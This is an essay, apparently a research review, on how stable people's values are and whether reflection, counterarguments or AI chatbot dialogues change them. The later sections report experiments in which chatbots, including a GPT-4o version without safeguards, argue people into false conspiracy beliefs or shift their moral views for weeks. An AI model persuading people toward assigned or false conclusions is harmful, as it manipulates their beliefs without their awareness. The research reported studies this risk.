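The dilemma study's 14% reversal rate compares two askings, so it belongs in the right-hand column, while the kidney figures belong in the middle one. The two studies therefore differ more than they appear to. If everyone in the dilemma study had given whichever answer they preferred about 92% of the time, that alone would have produced 14% reversals.

The same reasoning applies to a third asking. A person with a fixed leaning who has just switched will switch again half the time, however strong the leaning is. Ruth has an 18% chance of switching at the second asking, and a 9% chance of switching at both the second and the third (A, B, A or B, A, B). If she gave the same answer the first two times, she has only an 11% chance of switching at the third. Someone who has really changed their mind should instead tend to keep the new view. The participants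 in the dilemma study who switched once were the most likely to switch again, so as a group they looked more like Ruth than like people who had reached new conclusions.

Some people may still have changed their minds, but a few real changes would be hard to see among so many ordinary switches. Varying the delay between the two answers could help detect them. Switches that come from a fixed leaning should be as common after an hour as after ten days, whereas real changes should become more common as the delay grows.

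### Following 404 people over several sessions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. People who return that often are probably more conscientious than most. The researchers described each patient by eight details, including years of life gained, number of children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The measure of consistency was the one from the earlier kidney study:

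response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times the pair came up.

On average, participants departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven details favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

An instability of 20% means an average stability of 80%, which is closer to the result of tossing a coin than to perfect consistency. Stability can't fall below 50%, because the "usual" patient is whichever one the person chose more often. Someone who tossed a coin every time would be about 66% stable, on average, for a pair that came up six times.

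Six repeated pairs can't reveal everything about how someone decides. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session. They then had the models from two different sessions predict the answers to the same 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

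Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. A fixed leaning would not explain that decline, so some participants probably changed how they decided. But the correlation was only −0.12, and the study lasted less than two weeks for most participants.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four types.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Way of deciding | People | What their choices suggest |
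|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple approach and relied more and more on one detail |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Began with a more complicated approach and simplified it in the same way |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | Weighed many details in much the same way throughout |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Weighed many details, with different priorities from session to session |

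The researchers split the group at the median, so about half of the participants had to be labeled unstable, however consistent everyone was.

The participants whose answers were most stable used fewer details than those whose answers changed, and nothing in these results suggests that they were the most thoughtful. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with fewer criminal convictions will rarely change his answer, because he ignores almost everything that might make him hesitate.

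Slower answers were again modestly linked to lower stability, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each pair was for the participant and how many details he or she used. A hard choice could still cause both the delay and the change of answer, because a statistical estimate of difficulty won't capture every reason a choice feels hard, so thinking for longer may not be what makes people inconsistent. Still, the finding makes it less likely that carelessness explains most of the changed answers.

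Random choice may explain some, but can't explain all, of the changes among the 153 people who changed both their answers and their way of deciding. They were quicker than the 55 who changed only their answers, and a few may have been choosing almost at random. But when the researchers trained a model on one session of a person's choices, its predictions for the group of 153 grew worse over later sessions in three out of four tests. Purely random choices would have been equally hard to predict throughout.

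### Tired, or clearer about what matters?

The people with stable answers came to rely more heavily on whichever detail mattered most to them. Suppose Ruth begins by weighing all eight details, but by her fourth session she looks at little except the years of life each patient would gain. She may be tired, since a session took about 22 minutes and reading one line is less work than reading eight. Or she may have discovered, after nearly two hundred pairs, what she really cares about. Some psychologists think people form many of their preferences while choosing, starting with a complicated approach and simplifying it as they go.

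Her early answers are the better guide to her values if she was tired, but her later ones are better if she had worked something out. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer who saw only her choices could not tell which had happened.

The researchers asked the people who finished all five sessions how they had decided. Those with stable answers tended to describe more details as important than their choices had reflected. This fits fatigue slightly better than a settled decision, since if Ruth had concluded that only years of life mattered, she would presumably have said so. But only 132 people finished all five sessions, and some of them may have listed what they thought ought to matter. A long break would be a better test. After a month off, Ruth should go back to reading all eight lines if she had only been tired, but not if she had made up her mind.

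### Wishes for AI, 22 months later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much greater stability over a much longer period. In late 2023, researchers asked 1,500 people to describe in a few sentences how an AI language model should behave. Of the 530 people surveyed again about 22 months later, 488 (92%) agreed that their earlier answer still represented their preferences. Their experience of AI had changed a good deal in the meantime, with the share who used language models every day rising from 5% to 32%.

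However, Kirk and colleagues showed people their old answers before asking whether they still agreed, whereas participants in the kidney studies had to decide afresh each time. Kirk's participants had a much easier task, because they only had to approve a reasonable paragraph rather than arrive at it again.

Participants could also edit what they had written, and 248 of them, nearly half, did. Most of the edits were short. Some only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions to a rule or dropped it. When the researchers sorted the wishes into 20 topics, only the wish for personally tailored guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because anyone who left their text alone was counted as wanting the same things as before.

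### Defending an answer one never gave

Experiments on choice blindness give a reason to be cautious about this method. People show choice blindness when they don't notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be free to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

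The researchers put the survey on a clipboard and printed some of the statements on a strip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck there and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. A woman who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email would turn back to find the same rating beside a statement that they should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the reverse of what they had intended.

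Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned suspecting only afterwards. About 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many went on to argue coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Indifference alone doesn't explain this, because nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating had been at the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better than others at spotting reversals, although politically active people were better at spotting them on current issues.

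These people may still have had moral views. We normally have no reason to doubt a form we have just filled in, and those who noticed a reversal tended to assume they had misread the question. But the experiment shows that people will sometimes defend a position largely because they believe it is already theirs, and they may even come to like it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in earlier experiments people showed a stronger preference for an option they had not chosen right after a researcher had passed it off as their choice. Showing people an old answer might therefore produce some of the agreement that the researcher is trying to measure.

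Kirk and colleagues did not deceive participants, and a paragraph in one's own words is harder to mistake than a number on a scale, so the 92% may well be accurate. But it lacks a comparison. If some participants had been shown a stranger's statement and 85% had said that it represented their preferences, the 92% would mostly reflect how agreeable the statements were.

### General wishes and hard cases

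Few people would object to many of the statements, such as that AI should be truthful, polite and unbiased. In this respect the statements resemble the easy kidney pairs, on which people were also very stable. Someone can want AI to be both honest and kind for years, and the two wishes conflict only when someone has to decide a particular case, such as what a chatbot should tell a man who has spent ten years on a bad novel.

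The same 530 people were much less consistent about particular cases. As part of the follow-up, they talked with four AI models at once, then rated each conversation and ranked the models by preference. The model with the highest-rated conversation was also ranked first in only 69% of trials, although participants gave the ratings and rankings in the same sitting. Someone could want the same things from AI for two years and still be unsure which of four conversations provided them.

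Being general doesn't necessarily make a value more stable. When people answered general moral statements again from scratch, their answers were about as consistent as answers to the sacrificial dilemmas. Hall and colleagues found that people accepted reversed principles about as often as reversed views on current issues. Unlike the kidney choices, the wishes for AI were general, mostly uncontroversial and in front of the participants when they answered. To find out which of these differences mattered, researchers could ask a general question that forces a choice, such as whether an AI should put honesty above kindness when the two conflict. They could then ask it again a month later without reminding people of their first answers.

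## Does thinking alone improve on a first reaction?

Thinking alone can improve a first reaction, but people who think without help often just find more reasons for what they already believed. They seem to do better when they get new material, such as evidence or a question they would not have asked themselves. It is harder to tell whether their second answers are wiser, because most of the experiments measure only whether people changed their views and whether those views became milder.

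### Two predictions

Most theorists of deliberation have concentrated on talk. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks people can do much of their deliberating silently. In his 2003 book *Reflective Democracy*, he recommends "deliberation within", in which people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about and ask what those others would say. One reason to favor this is that millions of citizens can't all talk to each other. Ruth could do it at her kitchen table by asking what the boy would say about a compulsory homework hour, and then what his teacher would say. If Goodin is right, she could get much of the benefit of the eight-person discussion without attending it.

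In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber give reasons to doubt that it does. Their argumentative theory holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Winning an argument takes reasons for one's own side, so people who search for reasons mostly find supporting ones. This does little harm in a group whose members disagree, because each person looks for the faults that the others overlook. But Ruth is thinking alone. If Mercier and Sperber are right, she will probably think of more reasons to find out what draws the boy to the computer, and become surer that she should.

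The theories conflict less than they seem to. Mercier and Sperber think people judge other people's arguments more fairly than they construct their own, so they would expect Ruth to benefit from reading a good case for firm rules. They disagree with Goodin about what she does when nobody gives her one. Goodin's theory requires her to come up with a good version of the teacher's argument herself.

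### Left to their own thoughts

Several of the experiments that Mercier and Sperber review suggest that thinking alone doesn't improve on a first reaction. In 1973, Sadler and Tesser played people a recording of someone who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Some participants then thought about the speaker, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the speaker gave more extreme opinions, more favorable of the pleasant speaker and less favorable of the unpleasant one. These opinions may have been no less accurate, but the participants had learned nothing new about the speaker in the meantime.

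Koriat and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and then asked some of them for reasons in favour of their answers. These participants were just as overconfident as those who gave no reasons, presumably because everyone had already been thinking of supporting reasons. Participants who had to give reasons *against* their answers were much less overconfident. These results support Mercier and Sperber's account of what people do without prompting, but suggest that Goodin's method can work if people are told to use it.

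In one experiment, thinking seems to have made moral judgments worse. Valdesolo and DeSteno let participants choose between a short, enjoyable task and a long, hard one, knowing that a stranger would get the other. They could also let a computer decide at random. People who gave themselves the easy task rated their own behaviour as fairer than the people on the receiving end did. This difference disappeared when the researchers kept participants' minds busy during the ratings. The participants apparently needed spare attention to excuse themselves. Rawls excluded judgments by people who stand to gain from them, and this experiment suggests that reflection makes that exclusion more important.

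For ordinary choices, such as between flats or cars, a few minutes' thought may make little difference. Acker's 2008 review of experiments on such choices found no significant advantage for conscious thought over choosing immediately.

Mercier and Sperber selected these studies to support a theory, and most of them have nothing to do with values. Even if reasoning evolved for argument, people may since have put it to other uses. Mercier and Sperber accept that it sometimes corrects a mistaken intuition. Their evidence suggests only that we shouldn't expect it to do so every time someone thinks a question over.

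### An Australian jury

The best-known evidence for Goodin's side comes from a citizens' jury, a small group who hear evidence about a public question and then discuss it. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved a lot of private reflection, than during the formal discussion that followed.

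The Equality by Lot blog post *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) discusses a jury that considered the Bloomfield Track, a road in Queensland. It concludes that if balanced evidence and arguments are enough, jurors should hear them without talking to each other, since talking can spread one person's mistake to everyone.

The study can't support that much, because the information came first. Suppose a juror starts 40 points away from the view she will eventually reach, and each stage closes half of the remaining gap. She will move 20 points in the first stage and 10 in the second, whichever stage is the discussion. To separate the effect of order from the effect of discussion, researchers would have to let some juries talk first. The information phase also gave jurors new evidence, so it doesn't show what people can do by thinking alone. Mercier and Sperber never denied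 that people can make use of new evidence.

Goodin's co-author Niemeyer later put much more weight on groups. In *How Deliberation Happens*, he endorses the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups.

### Explaining how a policy works

The result may depend on what people think about. If we ask Ruth *why* she favours finding out what draws the boy to the computer, she can answer with a principle. But if we ask her *how*, step by step, this would get his homework done, she may be unable to explain how knowing that he likes building things in a game would lead to him finishing his fractions.

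In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) predicted that people who struggled to explain how a policy works would become more moderate. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained how two of the policies worked and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and had earlier found it when people rated their understanding of toilets and combination locks.

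The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of the scale, so it ran from 0 to 3. Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 after the explanations. Some participants might have felt obliged to sound less certain after explaining a policy badly, so the researchers had a second group state their positions only after explaining. That group's average extremity was 1.19.

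A second experiment compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for one's position. Positions became less extreme among the 47 people who explained the policy, but not among the 65 who listed reasons, whose extremity did not change. In a third experiment, people with strong positions were less likely to give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

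The effects and samples were small, and the difference between explaining and listing reasons was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. Giving reasons strengthened people's existing beliefs, as the argumentative theory predicts. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found in a larger study that people's positions were more extreme when they set out their understanding of a policy.

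FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only these two attempts and records both as failures. The philosopher Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, cites several other studies that found the effect, and thinks the evidence as a whole favours it. He also describes an argument by Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Vives that explaining a policy moderates people's views only if they support it for its consequences. In their experiment, explaining moderated views on cancelling student debt and capping the price of medicines, but not on background checks for gun buyers or requirements for citizenship, which they think people treat as matters of principle. People can also start to treat a policy as a matter of principle as the parties take sides, which might be why an experiment that worked in 2013 failed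 eight years later.

This explanation is convenient for the original finding, but if it is right, the method will help least with values. Ruth may favour curiosity because she thinks it gets homework done, in which case asking her to explain how it does so could change her mind. If she thinks that forcing a child is wrong in itself, she can admit that she has no idea how the fractions will get finished without changing her view at all.

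Even when people do become more moderate, Levy doubts that this is always an improvement. Most people who support vaccination couldn't explain in any detail how a vaccine works. They support it because they trust people who can, and it would be a mistake for them to become less confident because they discovered that they couldn't explain it themselves. Similarly, Ruth may give her daughter a fixed bedtime on a doctor's advice. If she then finds that she can't explain how sleep helps memory, that gives her no reason to doubt the bedtime.

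### What reflection doesn't notice

If anyone can improve their moral judgments by thinking, professional philosophers should be able to. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem and of a well-known puzzle about a deadly disease. In the original puzzle, the disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them, so 400 will die. People like the programme better when it is described by the number saved than by the number who die.

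The philosophers were at least as sensitive as the other academics to the wording and order of the cases. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect of either wording or order. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed these findings.

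A short pause in a survey allows far less thought than a month of serious reflection, and some participants may not have used it to think at all. But there is also a reason to expect reflection to fail here. Suppose Ruth reads about the employer who watches her screen all day just before she reads about the boy. She may then feel more hostile to rules of any kind. When she reflects, she will examine the reasons for her answer about the boy, and they may be good. But she won't correct for the effect of reading about the employer, because she doesn't know that it influenced her answer.

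### Seven minutes with a chatbot

A person who reflects badly alone might do better if someone else asked the questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, tested whether a chatbot could ask them. They recruited 1,465 Americans, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making some people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

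1. Participants read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7.
2. They spent seven minutes on one of three activities, which the researchers assigned at random. Some watched an unrelated video. Some wrote about their view in response to three questions: what their main consideration was, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. The rest discussed the same questions with a chatbot.
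3. They rated the policy again.
4. They discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same activity, and then gave a final rating.

The chatbot had instructions not to persuade, praise or criticise. It replied in two or three sentences. It could ask how the policy would work in practice or raise an opposing consideration, but not a series of them.

| Activity | Changed their rating before discussion | Switched between for, neutral and against | Average move before discussion | Average move from first to final rating |
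|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 points | 0.79 points |
| Writing | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 points | 0.76 points |
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 points | 0.73 points |

More than one in six people in the video group changed their rating after watching seven minutes of irrelevant video. Writing raised that share by only about 6 percentage points, and the chatbot raised it by about 13. The chatbot also roughly doubled the number of people who changed sides, while writing made almost no difference to it.

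People who wrote also ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video (*d* = 0.14). Here *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 56% of the writers would be more extreme than the average video-watcher, compared with 50% if writing had no effect. This is weak evidence for the argumentative theory, because the researchers made 18 such comparisons at that stage without correcting for their number, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong.

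However, the result fits the replications of Fernbach and colleagues' work. The writers rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video-watchers did but, as in those replications, did not become more moderate. One of the three questions had even asked them to imagine an opponent's reasoning, as Goodin recommends.

The experiment's results also differ from the Australian jury's. The video group moved 0.70 points during the discussion, and even the chatbot group moved more during the discussion (0.55) than during the chat (0.42). But everyone had read the briefing before giving their first rating, so these figures leave out any change that came from reading it, whereas the jury study counted such change as part of the reflective stage.

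### Did the chatbot steer people?

By the end, the three groups had moved almost equally far from their first ratings. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people or influence them too much. But the similar movement shows only that the chatbot did not leave people further from where they began than a discussion alone would have.

But these totals measure the size of people's moves, not their direction. Suppose all ten people in one group move up a point, while in another group five move up a point and five move down a point. The average size of the moves is one point in both groups, but only the first group's average answer has changed. A chatbot could therefore push everyone towards the same answer without raising the total.

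The researchers' separate analysis of the direction of change is better evidence. On average, participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and hardly at all on broadcasting. The direction did not differ between the three activities. This is evidence against a lasting push in one direction on these policies, but not against a small push or one that moved supporters and opponents towards the middle.

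The final ratings also followed a ten-minute conversation with two other people, which may have undone some of the chatbot's influence. The chatbot group moved an average of 0.42 points and then 0.55, a total of 0.97, but finished only 0.73 points from where they started. About 0.24 points of movement cancelled out because people moved one way and then back. For the video group, the figure was 0.15. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. That may be true of many participants, but others seem to have changed their minds with the chatbot and changed them back during the discussion.

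People who consult a chatbot at home usually have no group discussion afterwards, so the ratings taken right after the chat matter more for them. At that point, the chatbot group had moved furthest. Researchers could test how much the discussion protects people by repeating the experiment with a chatbot that deliberately favours one side. If the totals still came out equal, they could not be used to detect steering.

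The chatbot's clearest benefit was to the discussions. Li and colleagues had a language model score every message for qualities such as how well it justified its claims and how it treated opposing arguments. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, while the writing groups did no better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy with their opponents than the writers did, and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons. Goodin hoped deliberation within would have roughly these effects, but here people needed a questioner. Better arguments are good in themselves, but these results don't show that people reached better conclusions.

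### Different issues, different effects

A larger project found that a chatbot's questions could make people more moderate, though not equally on every issue. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In both, an AI used Socratic dialogue to prompt people to spell out the arguments for their position. The first experiment compared this with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that only corrected their grammar. The dialogue moderated extreme positions on gun restrictions related to mental health significantly more than the alternatives did.

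The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The comparison with the grammar group makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation. The effect was largest for abortion, which is surprising if people hold most firmly to their principles. According to the paper, supporters of the two parties already agreed more about abortion than about the other issues.

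Asking people for supporting arguments didn't entrench their views, even though a simple reading of the argumentative theory implies that it should have. The transcripts suggest this was because participants considered other points of view more often, though their arguments got no better. A questioner who keeps asking for arguments, even without disagreeing, may remind people that somebody could disagree.

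The chatbot may instead have swayed some participants by suggestion. The effect was concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their views, people who were easily swayed by cues from political leaders, and people who seldom talked to supporters of the other party. The last group may simply have met an unfamiliar point of view. But people who readily take cues from leaders may also have taken the chatbot's question "what supports that?" as a hint that their answer was wrong. When the participants answered again a month later, only some of the effects had lasted.

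## What does it show if an endorsement survives a counterargument?

Surviving one counterargument shows very little by itself. Researchers use counterarguments to separate people who hold a value for reasons from people who hold it out of habit. Suppose Ruth, who wants the parent to find out what draws the boy to the computer, and the father who sets firm rules because his own father did each hear a persuasive case against their answer. The father can keep his answer by ignoring the objection, even if he can't meet it. Ruth may take the objection so seriously that she gives up a good answer because of a clever but mistaken argument.

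It can be reasonable to keep a view you can't defend. A trick in school algebra seems to prove that 1 equals 2. Someone who can't find the hidden division by zero should still believe that 1 and 2 are different, because that is far more certain than any line of the proof. Ruth could reasonably reject a slick argument for frightening children into obedience on the same grounds, even if she couldn't find the flaw. But the father can use this defense against every argument he dislikes, so it is more informative to test whether people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

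### Strong and weak arguments

Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested in 2012 whether counterarguments change a moral judgment, using a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Most readers condemn the act. In the couple's defence, some participants read a strong argument that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can produce unhealthy children, and this couple used contraception. Others read a weak argument that the act added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when participants had extra time to think before answering.

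That result would be encouraging if it were reliable, because it would mean that a little thought helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. But *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger for students who had time to reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a database entry on the original paper, lists two more failed replications. At least one of them repeated a different experiment from that paper, which used tricky puzzles to put people in a reflective mood.

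It still makes sense to give people time to weigh an argument they have just read. But two minutes may not be enough, and the argument may have been weaker than the researchers thought. The argument removes one reason for condemning incest, the risk to any children conceived. A student who thought that sex between siblings damages families could have understood the argument and kept the same view.

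### Reading the other side's reasons

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then showed them reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. People changed their decisions more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was small. In every group, most people kept their first decision.

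Some people would have switched anyway, as some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants did without reading any arguments. Comparison with the group who read only supporting reasons helps separate these switches from the ones the opposing reasons caused.

Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than the reasons against it, which the researchers interpret as bias. They may be right, but people who had judged fairly would show the same pattern. If Ruth chose to find out because she thought the reasons for it were stronger, she will still rate them as stronger when she reads them again. She may also have already considered and rejected the objections, in which case she has no reason to change her mind when a researcher repeats them.

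A better way to detect bias is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes a working paper by the economists Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton. They found that people say they would revise their political views if the facts were different, but mostly don't when they learn that the facts are different. Suppose Ruth says she favours finding out because it gets homework done. If she keeps her answer after accepting good evidence that it doesn't, homework was probably never her main reason.

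### Judgments people cannot defend

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed people about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together one night, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. People who condemned the couple mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both. Some eventually admitted that they had no reason but still insisted it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgments come mainly from intuition, with reasons added later.

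Royzman, Kim and Leeman replied in 2015 that these people did have reasons, which the interviewer had refused to accept. Some did not believe that the couple would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, the number of dumbfounded people was no longer statistically significant.

In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested whether people condemn the couple for taking a risk. We blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, and we wouldn't call that judgment dumbfounded. The more likely participants thought harm had been, the more wrong they judged such acts to be. They also judged the acts more harshly when the researchers drew attention to what might have happened.

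In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh and colleagues defend dumbfounding by arguing that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers doesn't show that the judgment was based on it. In their view, people should also be able to state the reason themselves and apply it consistently to other cases. When McHugh and colleagues applied this stricter standard, they again found dumbfounded people.

I think McHugh and colleagues are right that agreement is too easy a test, particularly since people in the choice blindness experiments fluently defended answers they had never given. But requiring people to state their reasons favours articulate people. A grandmother who has raised six children may sense that a boy is unhappy without being able to say how she knows. Consistency is a fairer requirement. If Ruth says forcing a child kills curiosity, we can ask her about a girl who won't practise the piano.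 If she would make the girl practise for an hour a day and can't point to a relevant difference, her stated reason probably isn't what guides her.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Stanley and colleagues gave participants ready-made reasons, but a chatbot can respond to what a particular person thinks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%, but hardly changed in a control group who talked to the chatbot about something else. In the experiment that included a follow-up, the drop persisted two months later. Belief also fell, though by less, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of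 the world.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors in the paper: the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 still show a lasting drop of about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

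People do change their minds when an argument addresses what they think, and the change sometimes lasts for months. This weakens the case for calling the participants in the 2018 study closed-minded, since they may have read arguments that didn't address their views. But moral views may be harder to shift than belief in a conspiracy theory, because facts can settle whether the theory is true but not whether discipline matters more than curiosity.

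Participants in the conspiracy study ended up closer to the truth, but the chatbot was instructed to argue in that direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as better than the arguments against it.

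The chatbot had some advantage when it argued for the truth. Belief shifts of 40 points or more were about twice as common when it argued against the theory (16%) as when it argued for it (7%). When the chatbot was told to use only accurate claims, its case for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against lowered belief by 11. The rise was smaller partly because the chatbot often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But even some mostly accurate conversations misled people, because the chatbot chose true facts that supported a false conclusion. A researcher therefore can't make a counterargument fair just by checking that each sentence is true.

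If a skilled arguer can shift true and false beliefs equally well, an endorsement that survives their arguments is no more likely to be correct than one that doesn't. We also don't know whether the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, corrected the misleading claims in the same session. After the correction, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

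### Opposite moral views, two weeks later

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured how long such changes last on moral questions. They gave 124 people 20 dilemmas about causing harm. In ten of them the harm brought a large benefit, and in the other ten a smaller one. Comparing the two sets gives each person two scores:

outcome score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

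rule score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − outcome score)

If Ruth rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and six of the ten with large ones, her outcome score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This score measures how much the size of the benefit affects her answers. Her rule score, which measures how strongly she rejects harm when the size of the benefit does not affect her answers, is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

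A week later, participants discussed every dilemma with one of two chatbots before answering again. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules, and people who talked to it had higher rule scores afterward. The other reasoned from overall consequences, and people who talked to it had higher outcome scores. Two weeks after that, participants answered once more without a chatbot, and both changes remained.

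Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which seems an understatement. The gap between the groups' rule scores fell from *d* = 0.90 to 0.53, and the gap between their outcome scores from 0.98 to 0.73. They also infer that people had internalised the arguments, but participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered the answers they had settled on with the chatbot.

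Each person talked to one of two chatbots, chosen at random, and two weeks later the two groups still leaned in different directions. Because both new leanings lasted, persistence can't show which was wiser.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a similar result from a smaller experiment. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

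| Scenarios | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean because the chatbot always argued in the direction that extreme ratings would tend to move anyway. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on this because their average rating started near the middle, so regression would not be expected to shift it much. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled regression out. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is still better evidence because the direction of the argument did not depend on participants' first answers.

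People found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues also conclude from this that people were unaware of the persuasion, but the ratings don't show this. Ruth could notice that a chatbot was pushing her to be more lenient and still like it as much as one that chatted about something else.

### Designing a fair test

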